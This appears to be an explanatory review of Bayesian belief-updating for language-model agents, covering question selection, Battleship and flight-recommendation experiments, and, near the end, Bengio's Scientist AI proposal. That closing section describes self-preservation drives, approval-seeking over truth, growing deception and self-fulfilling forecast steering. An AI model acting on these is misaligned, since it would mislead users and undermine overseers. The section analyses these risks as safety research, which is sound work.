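The value of information also has a weakness if the assistant looks only one question ahead. At 0.95, two questions can be worth asking even though one is not. If the user says "speed" twice, and the two answers err independently, the fast flight becomes the better choice. Asking both questions raises the chance of a correct booking from 0.95 to 0.981, but an assistant that considers one question at a time will never ask the first. Looking further ahead quickly requires too much computation, so Papamarkou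 and colleagues accept one-step approximations.

### The language model inside the loop

The flight assistant started with two hypotheses, one question and a known error rate. Most tasks don't specify these, but a language model can supply all three.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built such a loop for the game 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing from yes-or-no answers. On each turn, the language model:

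1. lists hypotheses that seem to fit the answers so far;
2. checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer, so that the system can drop those that do not fit;
3. proposes several questions that might divide the remaining hypotheses;
4. gives the probability of a "yes" to each question under each hypothesis.

The controller then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player already knew the hidden person or thing. For a man born in the twentieth century, "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits in the paper's illustration, because the candidates divide fairly evenly and each has a clear answer. A question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01 bits, because its answer is almost as uncertain but would stay uncertain even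 if the player knew who the man was.

Each category had 100 targets, and another copy of a language model gave the answers. Across all the set-ups that Choudhury and colleagues tried, the loop raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. They also removed parts of the loop one at a time. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

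| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask good questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full loop | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Language model picks the question from the same kind of list | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row, which shows the results without the check, is the most informative. GPT-4o listed hypotheses that contradicted answers it had already received, and choosing questions carefully did little to make up for this. On animals and things, the system did worse without the check than with no loop at all.

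However, the belief state in this loop is crude. It gives equal probability to every hypothesis that passes the check and zero to the rest. Choudhury and colleagues chose this because a full Bayesian update would need too many calls to the language model. Since the system repeats the check on every turn, one wrong answer from the user can exclude the true hypothesis for the rest of the game. A threshold on the probabilities makes the rule less strict, but the result is still not a Bayesian update.

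Film preferences were a harder test because a person's taste can't be summed up in a few words and questions about it don't have clear-cut answers. The system asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. The loop improved the ratings, but direct prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions.

The loop includes no penalty for asking a question, so it has no basis for deciding when to stop. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty from the value of each question and have the system act as soon as no question's value exceeds its penalty. They tested this rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, shopping online and a version of Qiu and colleagues' flight task in which the assistant may ask about preferences before it predicts the next choice. They compared it with alternatives that included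 asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the language model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Exceptions occurred in a game that mixed animals (worth 1 point) with diagnoses (worth 10), played with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. When a question cost 0.05, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best rival. At a cost of 0.10, it lost by 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. A system that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should, on average, score at least 0 if its probabilities are right. Unless the negative score was due to chance, the system overestimated how much its questions would help.

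This is plausible because the probabilities come from the language model. Dong and colleagues show it the conversation with a possible answer added and ask for a new set of probabilities, rather than applying Bayes' rule to the hypotheses. The decision rule is explicit, but the belief update happens inside the language model. The models' probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals, and diagnoses accounted for most of the points.

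Better calibration is the aim of Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *BayesAgent*. Their method, verbalised probabilistic graphical modelling (vPGM), has a language model name a few latent variables behind a problem, such as whether a search result is relevant, and describe in words how they depend on one another. The language model then estimates each variable and gives a probability for every possible answer. A numerical step combines these probabilities with the answers from several runs:

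final probability of answer k = (nₖ + λpₖ) / (n + λ)

Here nₖ is the number of runs, out of n, in which the language model chose answer k, and pₖ is the probability it stated for that answer. The method learns λ from examples, and λ sets how much the stated probabilities count. If the model states a probability of 0.6 for an answer and chooses it in two runs out of three, the result with λ = 2 is 0.64.

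On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, vPGM's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.05 percentage points, compared with 8.65 for the best-calibrated rival, and its accuracy was about one point higher. The structured prompt accounted for most of the improvement, bringing the gap down to 1.67 before the numerical step. In another test, the researchers attached irrelevant explanations to questions about pictures. The latent variable for relevance flagged 87 per cent of them, but it also wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the sound explanations. vPGM could give a controller somewhat more reliable confidence figures than the language model's own, but it does not choose actions.

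### A full test in the game of Battleship

The most complete experiment on this approach uses the board game Battleship, where a computer can list the possible hypotheses, unlike the vaguer ones of ordinary life. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game for two partners. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. The Captain has 40 shots to find them and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The Spotter sees the whole board and answers. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards.

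Each hypothesis is a complete arrangement of the ships. There are about a billion arrangements, and the system keeps a sample of them as weighted particles. A language model translates each question into a short Python function, which the system runs on every particle to find the boards that would give a "yes". The system assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so it multiplies the weight of boards that match the Spotter's answer by 0.9 and the weight of the others by 0.1. If boards with 40 per cent of the weight would give a "yes" and the Spotter says "yes", their share rises to 86 per cent. The other boards remain possible, unlike the hypotheses that BED-LLM deletes.

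Grand and colleagues used these particles for three decisions. To choose a question, the system takes up to ten suggestions from the language model and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. To choose a shot, it picks the tile most likely to hide a ship. To choose between asking and shooting, it compares the chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the chance after one more question. If the chance would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, it asks, because 0.95 × 0.60 is 0.57, which is more than 0.50. If the chance would rise only to 0.52, it shoots.

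The table gives each Captain's targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. The maximum is 1, and people averaged 0.615.

| Captain | Language model alone | Inference picks questions | Inference picks shots | Both | Also decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.782 |
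| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 | not run |

In each comparison, two players played the same board separately, and the one that sank the ships in fewer shots won. Without the three additions, Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, won 8 per cent of its comparisons with people; with all three, it won 82 per cent. The additions also raised its win rate against an unaided GPT-5 from 0 to 67 per cent, at about 1 per cent of GPT-5's cost. GPT-4o with the same additions also beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent of comparisons, at about 35 per cent of the cost. GPT-5 acted as Spotter for all the models, so the cheap Captains received answers from an expensive model.

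Better questions alone hardly helped the weaker models. The information from each of Llama's questions rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, out of a possible 0.531, and almost none of the questions were still redundant, yet its score rose by only 0.026. Llama failed to use the extra information that each answer in principle provided. Most of the gain came from using the particles to choose the shots.

Grand and colleagues showed that the language model contributed by testing a baseline Captain without one, which asks no questions and fires at the most probable tile. This baseline scored 0.614, about the same as people. Llama alone scored 0.367, and the two together scored 0.764. The combination needed 21 shots per game, compared with about 29 for the baseline, so the questions were clearly useful once the controller could combine the answers.

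GPT-5 did not improve significantly with inference over questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective versions of these strategies internally. They could not afford to run GPT-5 with all three additions, so the table does not show whether the complete system would have helped it. On this evidence, a controller can substitute for much of a language model's ability at low cost. It is much less clear whether a controller adds anything to the strongest models, and newer ones may need it less than GPT-5 did.

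Bayesian inference is also unusually easy in Battleship. Researchers wrote the program that generates possible boards, and the true board is always one of them. The rules never change, the ships never move, and a game lasts at most 55 turns. The experiment can therefore show how much correct inference helps when the hypotheses are right, but not what happens when the real cause of an outage is missing from the list, or whether a language model could have written the board generator. Grand and colleagues repeated the test on *Guess Who?*, where Llama's success rate rose from 30.0 to 72.4 per cent and GPT-4o's from 61.7 to 90.0 per cent, but that game also has a fixed set of possibilities.

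Translation remains a weak point even here. Across 15 language models playing as Spotter, writing a program after reasoning in words raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 points over answering directly. But one of the paper's sample programs, for the question "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?", searches column 5 instead of Row e. The allowance for one wrong answer in ten limits the damage from such an error, but it treats errors as random, and a model that regularly confuses rows with columns would repeat the same error.

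### Other ways to run an agent

The obvious alternative to a controller is a good prompt. Developers commonly write instructions such as "ask if anything is unclear" and let the language model decide when to ask, which tool to use and when it has finished. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that this works well on short tasks where mistakes do little harm, and that there is limited evidence that the lack of an explicit probability model holds such systems back. But they argue that on longer tasks uncertainty accumulates, sources of evidence overlap and trade-offs become sharper, which makes fixed instructions hard to write.

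The games support this reply for weaker models. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's questions were worse than those chosen by arithmetic. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, prompting a model to ask when unsure gave inconsistent results. GPT-5's performance in Battleship supports the rival. None of these games is long, so they do not test the part of the reply about length.

Other alternatives keep the mathematics of decision-making but drop the belief state. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to take actions that earn reward, and it could learn when to ask without storing a probability for "price-minded". Robust control chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Papamarkou and colleagues respond that an explicit belief is most useful when a system has to decide whether information is worth obtaining or when to call in a person.

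The flight example supports their argument against robust control. An assistant that plans only for the worst case treats beliefs of 0.727 and 0.99 the same, because the booking could be wrong in either case. Their argument against reinforcement learning is weaker. A trained system may ask at the right moments without its designers having to specify any likelihoods. The controller's advantage is that its designers can change the penalty for asking a question by changing one number, whereas a trained system may need retraining unless its training already varied that penalty. Reinforcement learning also tends to need a simulation built for each task, as Dong and colleagues point out.

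Papamarkou and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They offer seven design patterns, such as treating messages as observations and carrying beliefs about each tool from one task to the next, and say that their examples are not "fully instantiated end-to-end algorithms". Some details would need fixing before use. For example, their suggested formula for reliability weights penalises each agent for its total past error on the tasks where the controller called it. Suppose one agent gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 tasks, and another gave it 0.1 on its only task. With the formula's sensitivity setting at 1, the second agent gets a weight nearly 3,800 times larger than the first because it has had fewer chances to be wrong. Using the average error instead would fix this.

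## The case for letting the language model do the inference

A separate module can only weigh hypotheses that somebody has written down, using evidence that a language model has translated for it. Writing down the hypotheses and translating the evidence both lose information, and neither would be necessary if the language model could combine the evidence itself. The argument that language models can do this starts with a theory about what text prediction rewards.

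### Why predicting text rewards inference

Suppose a language model's training text includes the booking records of thousands of travellers, half of them price-minded and half speed-minded, as in the flight example. The records don't include the travellers' types. After the choices cheap, cheap, fast, the next choice is cheap in about 63.5 per cent of cases, the same figure that the assistant calculated from its belief state, and training penalises any other estimate. A network that predicts well after every such record therefore behaves as if it had inferred the traveller's type. Ordinary documents also have hidden sources, such as an author, a topic or a format, and the opening lines give evidence about them. *Everything Is Prediction* therefore describes next-word training as a form of amortised inference.

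Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", continues with "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, and such lists don't resemble most documents.

In their setup, each training document has a hidden concept, drawn from a prior. The concept fixes the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each. One concept might be short biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. Its prediction is then

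p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts (an integral if they are continuous). So the prediction is Bayesian by assumption. The theorem is about whether it settles on the right concept even though a prompt is not a normal document. In a biography, "German" leads to an occupation, not to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these unnatural joins could favour a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that if each example carries more information in favour of the right concept than the joins can cost, the weight on every rival concept shrinks to nothing as examples accumulate. The model's top answer then becomes the best possible one.

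Suppose each example favours the right concept by a factor of 10 on average, while a join can favour a wrong one by a factor of at most 4. The net factor is at least 2.5 per example, so ten examples give odds of roughly 9,500 to 1. If a join could favour a wrong concept by a factor of 12, the theorem would give no guarantee.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. By altering the data, the researchers found that the hidden concepts were crucial to this learning.

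The theorem is weaker than the phrase "implicit Bayesian inference" suggests. It assumes that the training distribution included the right concept, and it covers the model's top answer after very many examples, but not its probabilities after only five examples. Even the small networks were sensitive to the order of the examples, and *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real language models only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency.

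### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

The flight experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how far language models fall short of this ideal and how much training can help. After each of the five rounds, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing scores 33 per cent. The exact Bayesian assistant scored 58 per cent after one round and 81 per cent after five.

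Eight untuned language models, released in 2024 and 2025, scored between 37 per cent and 58 per cent (Llama 3 70B) after five rounds. Most had hardly improved since the first round. People who played the assistant for a subset of the users reached 47 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step, describing the flights only in numbers, or extending the conversation to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) suggests that untuned models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

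Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models separately on two sets of conversations. In the first set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the second, the exact Bayesian assistant made the recommendations and often guessed wrong in the early rounds. They call training on the second set Bayesian teaching. Both sets had ten conversations for each of the 624 simulated users. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round.

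| Task | Model | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
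| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models learn better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, many of them wrong, than from correct answers. In the first round nobody can know what the user wants, so the correct answer is mostly noise to a model trained on it. The assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the model can also see. In principle, training on correct answers should lead to the same probabilities, since this is the usual method for amortised inference, but it may need more than these 31,200 recommendations to average out the noise. Qiu and colleagues' own hypothesis is that training on the guesses makes a model stay uncertain when the evidence is weak.

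The models were trained only on flights. Choosing hotels is a similar task with different features, and an exact assistant is still easy to write for it. Web shopping is much harder to formalise because the products are real, with long descriptions, and nobody can easily list every preference a shopper might have, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The fine-tuned models improved there too, which is the best evidence in the paper for training the language model instead of adding a separate module. But the advantage over training on correct answers was smaller, at 3 to 12 percentage points compared with 13 to 15 on flights, and models trained directly on shopping data did better than those trained on flights.

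The researchers also recruited 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Every system did worse with them than with simulated users, because their choices did not always match their stated preferences. With these users, the models trained on the exact Bayesian assistant's guesses did better than the assistant itself. The assistant assumes that users always pick the flight that best fits their preferences, so one careless choice can permanently rule out their true preferences. A likelihood that allowed for such mistakes, like the allowance for wrong answers in Battleship, might have closed the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this module than against modules in general.

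One objection to Bayesian teaching is that it still needs an explicit Bayesian model, though only during training, and someone has to define that model's possible preferences, prior and likelihoods. Supporters can answer that a single teacher built for an artificial task improved performance on shopping, where no such teacher exists. Training on correct answers instead needs no Bayesian model, and on flights it produced between half and two-thirds of the gain from Bayesian teaching.

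Reinforcement learning can also train a model's beliefs, but it still requires someone to compute a reference probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a reward of 1 − (p̂ − p*)², where p̂ is the probability the model states and p* is the reference probability. If the reference for "price-minded" is 0.670, a model that states 0.9 earns 0.947 out of a possible 1.

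The main experiment in favour of training, by Qiu and colleagues, also found that a small explicit component can help when the task is simple enough. They asked the language models to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then passed the ratings to the exact assistant's decision rule. This hybrid generally did better than asking the models for a flight directly.

### Inside the fine-tuned network

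A model could copy the assistant's recommendations without forming similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* by examining the internals of Qiu and colleagues' networks, mainly the Gemma versions. Bayes accuracy, the share of recommendations that match the exact assistant's, was 0.84 after training on Bayesian guesses and 0.69 after training on correct answers.

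Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. The model trained on Bayesian guesses also made more sensible mistakes. When its recommendation was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the exact assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the other model, these figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

The researchers then used probes, simple linear formulas trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 25 of 42, the probes could approximately recover the exact assistant's beliefs about the user. Before the final round, the recovered beliefs diverged from the assistant's by an average of 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers, where zero is a perfect match. The probes could recover almost nothing from the untuned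 model.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the network's beliefs. They averaged its activity over many conversations with users who shared a particular preference, such as for low prices, and blended that average into a new conversation. If the network uses its belief, its recommendation should change whenever the exact assistant's would change under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on Bayesian guesses matched this pattern with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. Blending in random activity of the same size had almost no effect.

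Swapping beliefs between the models transferred part of the advantage. Beliefs from the model trained on Bayesian guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the first model's score from 0.77 to 0.61.

The match with Bayes' rule is incomplete, though. Changing the activity at a single layer and word did nothing; the edit had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the exact assistant's decision rule, Bayes accuracy rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the network was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed. Most of the remaining error seems to come from errors in the beliefs or from the probes' imperfect reading of them. For the model trained on correct answers, applying the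 same rule to its decoded beliefs raised accuracy by 0.09, so that model had information about the user that it was not using.

In a further experiment, the researchers restricted which parts of the conversation the network could draw on. Accuracy fell to 0.68 when it had to gather all the evidence at once, and to 0.56 when it had to pass a running belief from round to round. Although both restrictions reduced accuracy, the network seems to work more like the version that gathers the evidence at once. If so, it has no compact belief state that could replace the history, and it would need the whole record in its context however long the task became. The experiment covers only five rounds, so it cannot show how quickly accuracy would fall over fifty.

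### Models that reason before they answer

None of these networks was a reasoning model, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how such models would do on the flight task. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test with four buttons. One button is biased and shows red nine times in ten, while the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then has to identify the biased one. A red result multiplies a button's odds of being biased by 1.8 and a green result divides them by 5, so it takes three reds to make up for one green.

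An optimal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games and people in about 61 per cent. The best language models roughly equalled people. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had an average posterior probability of 52 per cent without extended reasoning and 80 per cent with it. Eight models played both with and without extended reasoning. With it, their success rate was an average of 40 percentage points higher in 15-round games than in two-round games, so they were using the additional evidence.

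Extended reasoning cut the losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several models read the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them were worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Extended reasoning therefore helped least with choosing what to find out next, which the Bayesian controllers do using value of information or information gain.

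### Will larger models close the gap?

Methods that improve with more data and computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with hand-written structure. Supporters of letting the language model do the inference expect the same here. In Xie and colleagues' artificial data, larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites work by Akyürek and colleagues in which networks' in-context methods approach Bayesian estimators as the networks grow. The Battleship results also fit this view because explicit inference helped weak models a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all.

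Yet larger models are not better at every part of the inference. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models saw 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next. If all biases are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which is 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 tosses. Small models' predictions stayed too close to one half, while larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

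In another task, the models had to infer which of four types a user belonged to from the user's ratings of 50 films. Larger models identified the type more accurately but were not reliably better at predicting the user's next rating. Asking a model to assume its inferred type was correct sometimes improved its predictions, which is a small step towards an explicit belief state. The models are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

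*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) finds a similar gap. It compares the probabilities that 46 models assigned to possible continuations with an exact posterior. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, was right 86 per cent of the time but scored only 0.33 for closeness to the posterior, below the median of the models tested. Among models trained only to predict text, accuracy and closeness to the posterior were uncorrelated.

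A model can be accurate in this way because a correct answer only requires the right hypothesis to rank first. That may be enough for a system that only has to answer, but a system that has to decide whether to ask another question needs accurate probabilities. However, the test reads probabilities directly from the network's output, and a model that gives poor probabilities there might still calculate good ones when it has time to work through the problem.

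### The cost of exact inference

Exact Bayesian inference needs much more computation as the number of features grows. The flight task has four features and 625 combinations of attitudes, but ten features would give 9.8 million combinations and twenty would give about 95 trillion. A trained network answers in a single pass without enumerating them. Qiu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with up to eight features, and the models' accuracy relative to the exact assistant fell only moderately.

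The same argument applies on a larger scale to learning. Comparing every possible model of the world and weighting each by its posterior probability is computationally infeasible, while gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, finds one good model with a feasible amount of computation. With almost any realistic compute budget, a developer will get better results from gradient descent.

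This argument is strong against a Bayesian treatment of everything the language model has learned, but much weaker against a module for one task. A belief over five possible causes of a system failure takes almost no computation to update, and sampling methods can handle many problems that are too large to enumerate. With twenty flight features, a designer could also track each feature separately and store 100 probabilities instead of 95 trillion, though this would ignore any connection between features.

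Gradient descent also gives no guarantee about how far the network's answer is from the posterior. An engineer can check a particle filter by running it again with more particles and seeing whether the answer changes. A fine-tuned network that answers in one pass has no comparable check, although a reasoning model can spend longer on the problem. Researchers who train networks to approximate posteriors for safety have to deal with this lack of a guarantee.

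### When the model writes its own module

A language model that can run code can do the arithmetic outside its own network. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use this to challenge the premise behind most of the systems described so far, that language models cannot update beliefs properly. The models they tested generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. When allowed to reason, modern models computed exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When also given tools, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Filbry, Melo and Gal conclude that separate systems for updating beliefs may no longer be necessary.

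In their main test, ProteinWorld, a model chooses experiments to identify the class of a fictional protein. The names and probabilities are new each time, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training. Each class has hidden attributes, which the experiments measure imperfectly. In an invented example, proteins have an average weight of 10 in class A and 14 in class B, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The scale adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, so measurements in either class have a standard deviation of 2.5. A reading of 11 then raises the probability of class A from 0.5 to 0.655.

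This version has a formula, but the harder worlds don't, because the likelihood requires averaging over every possible value of the hidden attributes. A program can estimate that average by simulating thousands of proteins, and a short script is far better suited to this than reasoning in words.

Such a script is itself an explicit probabilistic module, so the success of this approach supports the case for modules as much as it weakens it. The remaining disagreement is over whether people should build the module in advance or let the language model write one when it needs it. Writing one on demand is more flexible, and it benefits immediately from improvements in the language model.

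The best reply is that ProteinWorld tests whether a model can compute a posterior, which is only part of the work. The researchers supply the prior, and the models must also know how each class and experiment behaves, since nobody could compute the exact posterior otherwise. Real users don't provide likelihoods, and a language model that has to make them up can write a valid program with the wrong meaning, as the translation systems did with injured athletes and canoe crews.

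Scripts written separately for each step may also use different likelihoods. Suppose an assistant's first script uses likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 for a cheap choice and puts "price-minded" at 0.670 after cheap, cheap, fast. If the language model estimates 0.7 and 0.4 in a later script, the same three choices give 0.605, so the belief changes without new evidence. Reusing the first script at every later step would prevent this, but the system would then have a fixed module.

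## Training a network to be an honest Bayesian predictor

Qiu and colleagues could train a network on the guesses of an exact Bayesian model because that model was easy to build for 624 kinds of user. Yoshua Bengio wants to train a network to approximate a far larger posterior, covering any claim about the world that a sentence can express. Nobody can compute that posterior, so the network has no exact predictions to copy. In his approach, the explicit probability model defines the training target, and the trained network supplies the probabilities at run time.

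Bengio's motive is safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are building AI agents, systems that plan and pursue goals, without knowing how to set those goals safely. A network that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training on people's approval then favours pleasing answers over true ones. Bengio calls the resulting goal-directed behaviour, which no designer specified, implicit agency. His alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing any goal.

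### Averaging over theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) × P(y | x, τ)

Here D is the data, x the context of the question, y the answer and τ a theory. The flight assistant used this formula with two theories about its user to calculate a probability of 0.635 for another cheap choice.

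A neural network would approximate this sum by amortised inference. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with a single best solution, so that more compute brings the network closer to the right probabilities. They contrast this with current systems, which some experiments suggest become more prone to deception with more training compute.

They foresee three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions that other AI agents propose, and supporting research on safer superintelligent systems. They argue that none of these requires the system to have goals. A scientist can use the system's probabilities to find the most informative experiment, much as Murphy's agent picked the measurement for which its models' predictions differed most.

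### Keeping claims apart from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into definitions and theorems. The plan centres on the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, gives an example in its introduction, *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the output for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is 0.05.

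Before training, software labels every record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the FAQ did say this. The truth of the claim itself is a separate latent variable, and the rest of the data should make the claim very improbable. Bengio and colleagues call statements labelled this way "epistemically contextualized".

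An invented example shows the benefit of this separation. Suppose the prior probability that a chemical compound is toxic is 0.1, and that a laboratory will report toxicity with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.2 if it is not. One report of toxicity raises the probability to 0.333, and three independent reports raise it to 0.910. But if the second and third laboratories only repeated the first one's report, the probability should stay at 0.333. Unlike a network that learns only which words tend to follow "the compound is", the Predictor has a variable for the toxicity itself, and the source and date on each record give it some chance of detecting the copies.

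During training, a second network called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include the statement "X is true". The Predictor therefore trains on estimating the probability of claims that no record settles. It can also use the Explainer's statements at run time, by assigning probabilities to several sets of them and averaging the results. For a mathematical conjecture, one of these statements might be a proof sketch. People can read the statements to see part of the reasoning behind a probability.

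The Predictor is trained to match the posterior obtained by conditioning a broad prior on the labelled data. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. The training objective has to be zero when the Predictor matches this posterior and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has little data or a bad prior.

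The paper lists requirements for the labelling software and the training objective but does not supply a finished version of either. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train the Predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor should be able to match ordinary language models at predicting text, because the labels add information and remove none, but they have not tested this.

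### The argument against hidden goals

An accurate predictor could still have goals. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who has to forecast his team's World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true after their release could likewise favour a predictor that influences outcomes to match its forecasts.

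The first premise of the safety argument is therefore that training ignores the consequences of the Predictor's answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The developer fixes the dataset in advance and may not reward or select a version of the network based on what happened after release. Later observations can enter the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

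The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically. If two futures are equally probable given the past and their labels are swapped, a consequence-invariant training process treats a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, and the exact posterior does not change. In one of the paper's examples, published forecasts nudge a point left or right along a line. An invariant Predictor cannot push the point towards +5 from both sides, because its pushes on one half of the line have to mirror those on the other. But it could push the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many kinds of steering, but not all.

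The second premise is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that checks a chatbot's messages might have to approve a hundred manipulative messages to each of a hundred users before the chatbot severely damaged their mental health.

The third premise follows from this, that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with about the same training loss (their measured distance from the target). If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

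The last premise is that training does not make dangerous Predictors much more common at a given level of loss. Training strongly favours accuracy, but nothing in it singles out the particular errors that would let a harmful plan succeed. Together the premises give the bound

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most by which training multiplies that fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

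The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so a researcher cannot estimate R for accurate Predictors by generating networks and counting. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ also assumes that the errors are independent. A Predictor that did not recognise slow manipulation as harmful would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one in 1,000 Predictors had this flaw, R would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors at each level of loss, which could refute a claim that R is small but could not confirm it.

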